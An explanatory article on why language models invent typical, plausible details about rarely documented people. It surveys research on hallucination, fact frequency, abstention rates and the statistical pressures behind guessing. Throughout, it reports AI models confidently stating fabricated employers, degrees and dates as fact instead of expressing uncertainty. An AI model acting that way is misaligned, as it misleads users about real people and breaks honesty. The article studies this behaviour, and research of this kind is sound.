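# Why language models invent plausible, typical details about people who are rarely written about

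## What is a schema-consistent fabrication about a person?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked about a person, it will usually write a fluent short biography, even if its training text contained little about them. In that case, the details are often false in a recognisable way. The model invents an employer or degree that people of that kind commonly have.

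The programmer Simon Willison recorded a mild case in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (November 2025). He asked a version of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, to generate a conference bio for "Simon Willison", a request he tries on many models. This was a "Think" version, which writes out working notes before it answers. In its notes, the model correctly linked him with his blog and with Datasette, his tool for exploring databases, but wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of its competitor Anthropic. Willison adds that other models frequently make him chief technology officer of GitHub.

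Willison is fairly well documented. According to his *About me*, he has kept his blog since 2002 and co-created Django, a widely used framework for building websites. His case therefore shows how true and invented details mix in one answer, but it provides little evidence about people known only from a single obituary or court notice. The extreme case is a name that refers to no one. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, found that models treat these concepts much as they treat rare ones.

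### How text ends up in weights

Developers build a model like Olmo 3 in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, then another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

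Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example answers, then to prefer the better of two answers, and finally reward it for answers that pass a check. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2, the previous generation, was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, of which 1.6 billion, or about one in 2,900, were for post-training. Whatever a model can state about an ordinary person almost certainly comes from pretraining. Post-training mostly affects how it answers, including whether it answers at all.

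A trained model works from its weights, without a copy of its training text. The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights and was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, more than 170 per weight. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. The weights contain no separate record for each person, like a personnel file, that could be complete or blank. The same weights that link Willison to Datasette also encode the usual pattern of programmers' biographies and the companies that appear in them, and all of this influences each token the model produces.

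### One biography, slot by slot

A conference biography follows a genre template, which sets what the text should mention and in what order. According to Olmo 3's notes on Willison, such a bio usually covers current role, past positions, notable projects and perhaps some achievements. Each of these is a slot, and the value that goes into it is a filler. The true fillers are easy to find, because Willison publishes his own bio and PyCon's *Simon Willison*, the speaker page from that year's conference of Python programmers, describes his work at the time.

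| Slot | Filler in Olmo 3's notes | Filler in his own biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | developer, entrepreneur, author | independent open source developer |
| Company co-founded | Cohere | Lanyrd, in 2010 |
| Current role | works at Anthropic | builds open source tools for data journalism |
| Notable project | Datasette | Datasette |
| Writing | a popular blog | a blog, since 2002 |

In the second row, the slot belongs in Willison's biography and only the filler is wrong. He did co-found a start-up, which the ticketing company Eventbrite later bought. Someone who knew only that a man writes software and is known in the technology world might think he had founded a technology company, and in 2025 an AI company would have been a reasonable guess. This general knowledge of what a kind of person or event is usually like is called a schema. The template has a slot for a company name,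 and the schema narrows down which names would sound right.

Some of the template's wording is visible in the training data. The Allen Institute's OlmoTrace tool finds stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in its training text, keeps the longest and most unusual, and displays up to ten documents for each. For Willison's bio, it found the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" in a biography of a New Yorker called Matt Hall. None of the documents concerned Willison, and he found the results disappointing. The match is still fairly good evidence about genre, since it shows a stock sentence that needs only a name and a city. It can't show more than that, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matched documents as causes of the output.

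The vocabulary of slots is older than language models. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, proposed that memory stores "frames" for stereotyped situations, such as a child's birthday party. The slots of a frame normally come already filled with default values, so that it holds many details "whose supposition is not specifically warranted by the situation". Minsky, who placed the idea in the tradition of the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's "schema", attached his defaults loosely, so that observation could displace them. A written biography has no such looseness. "Works at Anthropic" and "created Datasette" stand side by side in the same flat indicative, and a reader cannot tell the default from the record. (None of this implies that a language model contains frames. The terms describe its output.)

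*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the slots stay the same while the fillers change. The researchers asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none of the models searched the web.

- ChatGPT's title was about boosting and online algorithms, at Carnegie Mellon in 2002.
- DeepSeek's was about algebraic methods in interactive machine learning, at Harvard in 2005.
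- Llama's was about algorithms for learning and playing games, at MIT in 2007.

All three answers gave the wrong title and the wrong year for the dissertation, which dates from 2001. The answers share details that an outsider could have guessed about a computer scientist of his generation, but differ on details that require knowing about him specifically.

Schemas constrain some slots more than others. A schema can rule out most possibilities for an occupation or a dissertation topic, but it supplies almost nothing about a birthday beyond the form of a date. The same researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn.

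A schema-consistent fabrication about a person is a specific claim that the model states as fact without an adequate basis, and that fits the schema for that kind of person. The claim can still be true. A model that guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries, but it has no better basis for the correct guess than for the others.

### Errors that look the same on the page

Several other failures produce a wrong employer or a wrong degree too, and they have different causes and different cures.

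Confusing two people who share a name is a different error from schema-consistent fabrication. If a model gives a village doctor the career of a footballer with the same name, every detail may be true of the footballer but attributed to the wrong person.

A model may also repeat a falsehood from its training text. Correcting the source would help prevent such errors, but it would not eliminate fabrication. Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model would generate errors even if its training text had none. It can be hard to tell whether a model repeated a particular falsehood or fabricated it. A search for exact phrases, like Willison's, cannot rule out a page in the trillions of training tokens that linked him to Cohere in other words.

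Another kind of error is misreading. Many assistants search the web and place the pages they retrieve in the model's input, but the answer can still contradict those pages. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) note in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that the word "hallucination" originally referred to failures of this type, which researchers also call faithfulness errors. The fix is better reading or better retrieval, and it hardly matters how much information about the person is stored in the model's weights.

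Failed recall, where the weights hold the fact but the question doesn't bring it out, is the hardest error to separate from fabrication. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as "encoded" if a model, given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, supplied it correctly in most of eight attempts. They tested recall with direct questions (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and reversed ones (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without working notes, and 11 to 12% with notes.

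So a wrong answer about a person does not by itself show that the model had no stored information to draw on. It is unclear how far this finding applies to obscure people, because the facts tested came from Wikipedia and Calderon and colleagues describe them as relatively prominent. Someone who appears once in a local newspaper is far more obscure, and a wrong answer about them is still more likely to mean that the model had stored nothing about them.

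### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues offer a test for making this distinction without access to the model's weights. The tester takes a question that the model has answered wrongly and asks it again under many conditions, using paraphrases that add no hints, differently worded instructions, and different levels of randomness in the choice of each token. Each response is either correct, a committed wrong answer, or an expression of doubt such as "I don't know". The label depends on the pattern of responses across all the conditions, including the original prompt.

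| Label | Correct answer under some condition? | Expressed doubt under some condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | yes | either |
| Expressed uncertainty | no | yes |
| Confabulation | no | no |

"Semantic illusion" comes from a trick question in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer two, even though they know it was Noah. "Confabulation" is a clinical word for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give, in good faith, to fill gaps in memory. Other writers use it more loosely. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), which checks an AI-written autobiography against the records of the real woman it describes, applies the word to any fluent, confident filling of gaps, even if the error doesn't survive rewording.

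The researchers tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions from two public collections. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten were enough for stable labels. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When an added instruction allowed the models to say "I don't know", semantic illusions stayed almost unchanged at 64%, but confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A request for a conference bio doesn't tell the model that it may say "I don't know".

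This finding is in some tension with Calderon and colleagues, who found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons. Both results can hold because Calderon and colleagues compared the overall distribution of scores under two styles of wording, which can stay the same even if some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Kim and colleagues looked only at failures and needed just one success among many attempts. For a typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the paraphrases produced the right answer in Gemma and 13% in Llama.

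That low bar matters when the test is applied to people instead of trivia. Kim and colleagues call their confabulation rate an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, since further paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. But lucky guesses can make the rate too low. If a model guesses independently among k equally likely fillers, the chance of at least one hit in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. Ten guesses at a birthday succeed less than 3% of the time. Ten guesses at a slot with ten plausible fillers, such as an occupation, succeed about 65% of the time, and the model would then be counted as having knowledge it never had. Real guesses repeat, so the true figure would be lower, but the test would still tend to miss fabrications about people whose lives are typical. Calderon and colleagues guarded against this better by leaving out guessable facts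 and requiring a majority of correct answers.

Willison's invented job at Anthropic may well be a semantic illusion, given how much text about him exists. He tried one wording, and another might have produced the right answer. Schema-consistent fabrication about sparsely documented people, however, is mainly confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense, because no rewording can bring out a fact that isn't in the model's weights. This is an inference from their definition, since they tested no biographies. Some answers also fit the definition without being fabrications, because a falsehood repeated on many web pages, or a settled confusion between namesakes, will persist through every paraphrase.

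## How does a model's accuracy depend on how often a person is written about?

Language models are right far more often about people who appear frequently in their training text than about people who appear rarely. Researchers established this between 2022 and 2024, mostly by measuring how often a model answers correctly. How much a model fabricates also depends on how often it answers when it can't give the right answer.

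Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they guess. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right, gave wrong answers to 75% and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, gave wrong answers to 26% and declined 52%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, o4-mini guessed at 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini at a third. This share, called the guess rate here, excludes lucky guesses because they count towards accuracy.

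### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many documents in a model's pretraining text were relevant to a given question (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022). They used software to find every mention of a particular person, place, organisation or thing in 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. This criterion is rough. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

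BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered trivia questions more accurately when more documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. It got about 25% right with around ten such documents and more than 55% with ten thousand. Counting documents that mentioned only the subject predicted accuracy less well. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times, that count no longer correlated with accuracy. So a model may not know a footballer's birthplace even if thousands of match reports name him, because few of them may mention where he was born.

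Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. Human annotators, who could read the background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that they are not. The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of English web pages, picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the collection) and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents had made the model more accurate. It hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

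The study did not measure guess rates. Each prompt had four answered questions followed by a new one, so the natural continuation was always an answer, and the researchers scored it only as right or wrong.

They also estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. They extrapolated this figure from the models of 2022, so it is more a measure of how steep the problem was then than a guide to later models.

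### Page views and lucky guesses

Few developers publish their training text, so a public measure of fame is useful. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from 16 types of facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia.

GPT-3, the strongest of the ten models tested, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, two open models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did much better than smaller ones on popular subjects but barely better on unpopular ones.

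Even these low scores probably overstate what the models had stored. The models were highly accurate on questions about the country of a person or thing, whether or not the subject was popular, and Mallen and colleagues suspect that they used clues such as the form of a name. When a type of question had few possible answers, models also tended to give the most common one. By contrast, accuracy was fairly low on questions about a person's occupation or who wrote a book, and in the larger models it rose with popularity, as one would expect if the answers came from stored facts.

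Scores on obscure people should therefore be compared with a no-knowledge baseline, the best prediction someone could make from how a fact is distributed in the population, without knowing anything about the individual. A model that calls every obscure Brazilian footballer a Brazilian will look well informed even if it knows nothing about the individual players. The plain accuracy figures for PopQA don't subtract correct guesses of this kind.

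### Right, wrong and unsure

The studies by Kandpal and Mallen did not offer models the option of not answering. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), Sun, Xu and colleagues told models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident, and counted right, wrong and missing answers separately. Their 18,171 questions covered films, books, academic work and general facts.

"Head-to-Tail" sorts lists of entities by popularity and divides each list into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. Of the people in the film database IMDb, 34,903 are in the most popular group, the "head", 87,645 are in the "torso", and 7.1 million, or 98%, are in the least popular group, the "tail".

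In the table, the guess rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly.

| Model | Popularity | Right | Wrong | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 20% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 36% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | torso | 13.2% | 33.0% | 38% |
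| Llama 2 (70B) | tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 41% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 were both less than half as accurate about obscure entities as about famous ones. But GPT-4's guess rate also fell by half, so it gave fewer wrong answers about the obscure entities. Llama 2's guess rate rose slightly, and its wrong answers increased. An older model, LLaMA with 33 billion weights, got 18% of all the questions right and 80% wrong, so it almost never replied "unsure".

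Models are reliably less accurate about people who are rarely written about, but the effect on fabrication varies by model. Sun and colleagues suspect that differences in post-training explain the pattern, though they did not test this.

GPT-4's remaining errors seem to be of the same kind. For example, when asked for the profession of TJ Singh, known for the film *John Carter*, it answered "actor", but Singh works in visual effects.

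### Scoring a whole biography

A biography may contain dozens of claims, so rating the whole text true or false discards most of the information about its accuracy. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead splits each text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. For example, "Simon Willison, a developer and co-founder of Cohere, created Datasette" contains three atomic facts: he is a developer, he co-founded Cohere, and he created Datasette. Only the Cohere claim is false, so the sentence scores 67%. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences combined supported and unsupported facts.

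The researchers sampled 183 people of varied nationality, profession and rarity, all with Wikipedia pages, and gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. Freelancers split the replies into atomic facts, starting from a draft that a model had produced. Other freelancers checked every fact against English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. For a biography *y*, the score is

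f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that Wikipedia supports) / (number of atomic facts in y).

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the biographies it wrote. Requests that it declined don't enter the average.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in pretraining text to 16% for the rarest. Its biographies averaged about 35 atomic facts, so a biography of that length about one of the rarest people would contain about 29 that Wikipedia does not support. Even with search, PerplexityAI's score also fell by half as people became rarer.

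Accuracy also declined from the beginning to the end of each biography. Min and colleagues give two likely reasons: other texts most often mention the opening facts, such as nationality and profession, and early errors lead to later ones. For example, a model that calls a chemist a painter will go on to describe paintings.

FActScore omits declined requests, so it can overstate a cautious model's accuracy. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests and InstructGPT 0.5%, which may explain some of the gap between their scores. A short biography of safe facts also scores better than a long one with more true facts. FActScore therefore measures how trustworthy a biography is once the model has written one, but doesn't measure the model's guess rate.

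Everyone in the sample also had a Wikipedia page, so nobody was truly obscure. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 15 models write about each of 7,919 entities that users had mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. Half of these entities had no Wikipedia page. An automatic checker compared the 118,785 texts with material from a web search. Models consistently made more errors about the entities without a Wikipedia page, and error rates also varied by subject area.

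### Names that refer to nothing

The less that has been written about a person, the harder it is to check what a model writes about them. Asking about invented concepts avoids this difficulty. For example, if nothing is called the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", any location a model gives for it is fabricated. Such questions have no accurate answer in the usual sense, so they can only measure whether the model answers.

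*PhantomBench* contains 62,411 such concepts. The researchers built them by recombining parts of real names and technical terms, and discarded any that appeared in a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and its date and location. The table shows the share of answers in which a model supplied information instead of abstaining, for a subset of the invented events, works and places.

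| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

Whether a model invents details depends heavily on how the question is phrased. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rarely accepted an invented name as real when asked whether it existed, but supplied a place 80% of the time when the question assumed that it did. A request to "write a biography of" someone also assumes that the person exists.

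Larger models were not consistently better at leaving the "where" questions unanswered. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 answered 36% of them, compared with 4% for the 8-billion-weight version. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate fell from 33% in the smallest model to 16% at 14 billion weights, then rose to 43% at 32 billion.

Llama 3.1 8B and the small Qwen models also abstained comparatively often on common, real concepts, so their low rates are partly due to a general reluctance to answer. The researchers also read 64 responses that had been counted as abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about something related.

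To test whether invented concepts are a good substitute for rare ones, the researchers compared them with real concepts that occurred at most 15 times in the same text collection, and with common ones that occurred at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare concepts and 0.31 with abstention on common ones. When models declined to answer about invented and rare concepts, they tended to express a similar mix of uncertainty, requests for context and suggestions of another name. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the thing existed and declined only to give the detail.

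That makes invented concepts a reasonable proxy, at least for comparing models, but a correlation does not show that the rates are equal. *PhantomBench* also covers only events, creative works and places, and the researchers removed people from the one source that had included them. Applying its rates to people therefore requires a further assumption. An unfamiliar festival name may look odd in a way that an unfamiliar personal name doesn't, since most combinations of a first name and a surname are plausible and many belong to real people.

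### Where things stood in late 2026

The most current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It is not a test about people. Models work without search, and they are told to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

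The firm's "hallucination rate" is a guess rate in the sense used above. If a model gives *i* incorrect answers and *p* partly correct ones, and abstains *a* times, the rate is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*). The formula leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model answered incorrectly on half of the questions it didn't get fully right, not that half of its answers were wrong.

In the first results, from 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. More accurate models did not necessarily guess less, and this was still true a year later.

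Artificial Analysis switched to a revised question set in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of those it missed. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, guessed on 4% of the questions it missed, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each guessed on 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the figure was 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, at 79%, in the standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

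The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The figures marked "about" here were calculated using that score, because the firm doesn't state them directly.

| Model | Right | Guess rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
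| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but there are so few of these that it gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5. It would lose most of that advantage on questions about people who are rarely written about. If a model could answer only 10% of the questions about a person, guessing on 57% of the rest would produce wrong answers to about half of all the questions, while guessing on 4% of the rest would produce wrong answers to fewer than one in 25. This assumes that models guess at the same rate as subjects get more obscure, but GPT-4's results on Head-to-Tail show that the rate may fall.

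The rates also depend on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% on the older set for the model that scored 4% on the revised set a month later, so figures from the two versions shouldn't be compared.

Older results on people come from OpenAI's tests of its own models on PersonQA. *OpenAI's New o3 and o4-mini Models Show Mixed Results on Hallucination Tests* (alby13, 2025) describes PersonQA as a set of questions paired with publicly available facts. Anand's list, copied from OpenAI's documents, gives GPT-4.5 an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 19%, and o4-mini 36% and 48%. Techzine reported from the same documents that the reasoning model o3 made more claims overall, and so produced more correct and more incorrect ones, but OpenAI did not know why.

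OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, reports how seven models performed on FActScore's biographies without web search. Their error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. No model exceeded 9.6% on the chart's two other tests, which cover concepts and objects. All the biography figures, including the lowest, are for people who have Wikipedia pages.

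Some models did well, however, in a small test about a person who is not a celebrity. In February 2026, the software researcher Monperrus (2026) sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" for *MonperrusBench* and checked the replies against his own life. He knows of no one who shares his name. Of the 33 models in his ranking, 13 made no factual errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four and Grok 4 nine. Monperrus received his doctorate at Rennes in 2008, but various models placed it in Lille or Bordeaux, or dated it to 2007 or 2009.

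The result shows that a model can write about a little-known person from its weights without inventing anything. But it comes from one prompt about one man, who has a substantial record of publications and software that a retired shopkeeper would lack. The ranking of the models is also erratic. The small o3-mini made no errors, while its successor o4-mini made seven, and GPT-4o-mini did better than the larger GPT-4o.

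Monperrus counted errors, so a model could do well by writing little. GPT-5-nano, one of the models that made no errors, wrote the shortest reply, and the longest was eight times that length. Qwen3-235B wrote that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus agreed, but classed the reply as a different kind of failure because it contained no biography.

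## Why does training fill a gap with a typical value?

In pretraining, a language model improves by giving more probability to the words that come next. If it can't tell one person from another, its best prediction is what is common among people of that kind, so we should expect it to fill gaps with typical values. It is harder to explain why the model states one of those values as fact, and why later training doesn't stop it.

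### Guessing an occupation

Suppose a group of people is 40% footballers, 30% politicians, 20% musicians and 10% scientists. A model has to complete the sentence "She made her name as a". It can tell from the context that the woman belongs to this group, but it has stored nothing about her. The model gives each occupation a probability, and training penalises it by −ln q, where q is the probability it gave her real occupation. If p is the true share of each occupation, the average penalty over many such people is −Σ p ln q.

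| Probabilities for footballer, politician, musician, scientist | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 nats |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1.28 nats |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.78 nats |

(A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) The second row, where the probabilities match the true shares, has the lowest penalty a model can get without knowing anything about the individuals. That penalty, 1.28 nats, is the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p ln p, and it is the no-knowledge baseline expressed as a loss. The model in the third row is almost sure of the most common answer, and it does far worse than one that spreads its probability evenly, because it is penalized heavily for the 60% who are not footballers.

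The probabilities in the second row describe the group accurately, but the model fabricates a detail when it has to write a single word. If the software draws the word at random according to these probabilities, it will be right 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). If it always takes the most probable word, it will be right 40% of the time, but it will call everyone a footballer, including the politicians, musicians and scientists.

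If a biography contains six details, each an independent guess with a 40% chance of being right, all six will be right in about 0.4% of cases (0.4⁶). At least one will be right in 95% of cases, so a reader who checks a single fact may well find it true. In real biographies, the guesses are not independent, since one wrong guess tends to lead to others.

The model could write that it doesn't know what the woman did, but Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is improbable if the training text contains no such retractions. People who write biographies normally know the subject's occupation or leave it out.

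### Learning the population before the person

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues followed this process in small models trained only on invented biographies (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025). They adapted the design from Allen-Zhu and Li, who had used similar biographies to study how models store facts.

The researchers usually created 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. They drew each value from a fixed list, such as the world's 800 largest cities, with every value on the list equally likely. They wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute, one of which produces "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". Each new biography used a new selection of templates in random order. For each person, they held back five templates per attribute for testing, so the model could succeed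 only by storing the fact and not a particular sentence.

In every template, the name and the type of attribute come before the value, so the model's loss on the value measures how much information it has stored about that person. For these lists, a model with no information about the person would have a loss of about 6.8 nats per attribute, which is equivalent to choosing among nearly 900 equally likely options.

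The loss reached this baseline very early. By then the model had learned what sort of value each sentence takes, so it would complete "is a native of" with a large city, but it had not learned which city went with which person. The loss then stayed at the baseline for a long stretch, with accuracy on individuals close to zero, before the model began to connect names with values.

This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. They take this as support for a statistical explanation, that training has to include the same person several times before the data provide enough evidence that the values belong to that person. They also found that during the plateau, the model forms the internal circuits for looking up a name. The same three phases appeared when they changed the learning rate, batch size and model size, and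 when they replaced the usual architecture with a recurrent one.

This order of learning helps explain why a model can write a convincing biography of someone it knows nothing about. The model learns the general pattern from every biography in its training text, but it can learn a particular person's details only from text about that person.

However, the experiment does not show a preference for common values, because Zucchet and colleagues made all the values equally common, so no city was a more typical birthplace than any other. The occupation example shows why a model should learn which values are most common when their frequencies differ, and Mallen and colleagues saw signs of this in PopQA.

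### How many mentions does a fact need?

The same experiments give a rough idea of how often a model must read about someone to learn their details. In one run, 83,000 people appeared equally often, in about 25 biographies each, and the model got 97.7% of their attributes right. In another, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared in about 89 biographies each and the other 120,000 people in about 11. The model was confidently correct about the celebrities, but its accuracy on everyone else was around 50%.

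These counts come from a model with 44 million weights trained only on biographies, so they don't apply directly to a commercial model. BLOOM got most trivia questions wrong when its training data contained only about ten relevant documents. Still, a person named in a single court notice falls far below all these figures.

Repetition may not be enough either. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model needs varied text to learn a fact in a form it can use elsewhere. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed this. In their experiments, shuffling the order of the attributes was crucial, and the model also needed some variety in the templates. Ten copies of one obituary on ten websites may therefore teach a model less than ten articles by different writers.

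A model can also forget facts it has learned. Zucchet and colleagues cite a study by Chang and others, which found that a large language model gave a fact slightly more probability each time the fact appeared in training, then gradually forgot it if it didn't appear again. The model doesn't forget the general form of a biography in this way, because the next biography repeats it.

Real text mentions people much less evenly than the training data in most of these experiments. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau became shorter, probably because the lookup circuits a model develops for familiar people also work for the rest. A model trained on real text may therefore leave the plateau by learning about famous people, while it still knows almost nothing about most others.

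### Too confident about strangers

The population average is not the whole explanation. Zucchet and colleagues tested a model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Its loss on these strangers rose above the no-knowledge baseline just as it began to learn about the people in its training data. If the model had only been falling back on the population average, its loss on strangers would have stayed at that baseline.

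A model scores worse than the baseline only if it gives high probability to wrong values. Lacking information is not enough. The model in the occupation example does this when it gives "footballer" a probability of 97%. "Footballer" is at least the most common occupation in that group, but in this experiment the model favoured particular cities for a stranger even though nothing in the data made them more likely than any others.

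The researchers leave open which people in the training data influence the model's answer about a stranger. They suggest thinking of the model's memory as a table that links names to values. As the table fills up, the names in it lie closer together, and the model becomes less able to detect that a new name is missing. On this view, the model might give a stranger the birthplace of someone with a similar name, much as it might mix up two people with the same name.

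So the false details in a biography may have two origins. The model may give a value that is common in the population, or one it learned from another person's biography. The second kind can still look typical, because one programmer's employer is usually plausible for another programmer. To separate the two, someone would have to repeat the experiment with attributes for which some values are much more common than others, and check whether the model's confident errors about strangers tend to be those common values.

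The model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about people it had learned about. It gave its top-ranked value a lower probability, and its probabilities were more spread out. Its output therefore gave some indication of whether a name was familiar, even though the model had no way to decline to answer in this experiment.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala asked how often a pretrained model must state falsehoods, given only some statistics of its training text.

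"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A model that helps people type should assign a high probability to "sandwich" after "tuna", and perhaps to "salad" too. But if a model made up such sentences at random, almost all of them would be false.

The first step is to estimate how many such facts the training text has missed. Suppose a text makes 1,000 statements about people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't give that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source should therefore be new about 20% of the time. In general, the probability that the next item is new is roughly the share of the sample made up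 of items that have appeared exactly once. This is called the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on Alan Turing's work.

The second step uses calibration. A model that generates text is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. If 20% of real statements about birthdays are new, a calibrated model will also make new statements about 20% of the time. But it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of its new statements will be false.

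In its simplest form, the result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

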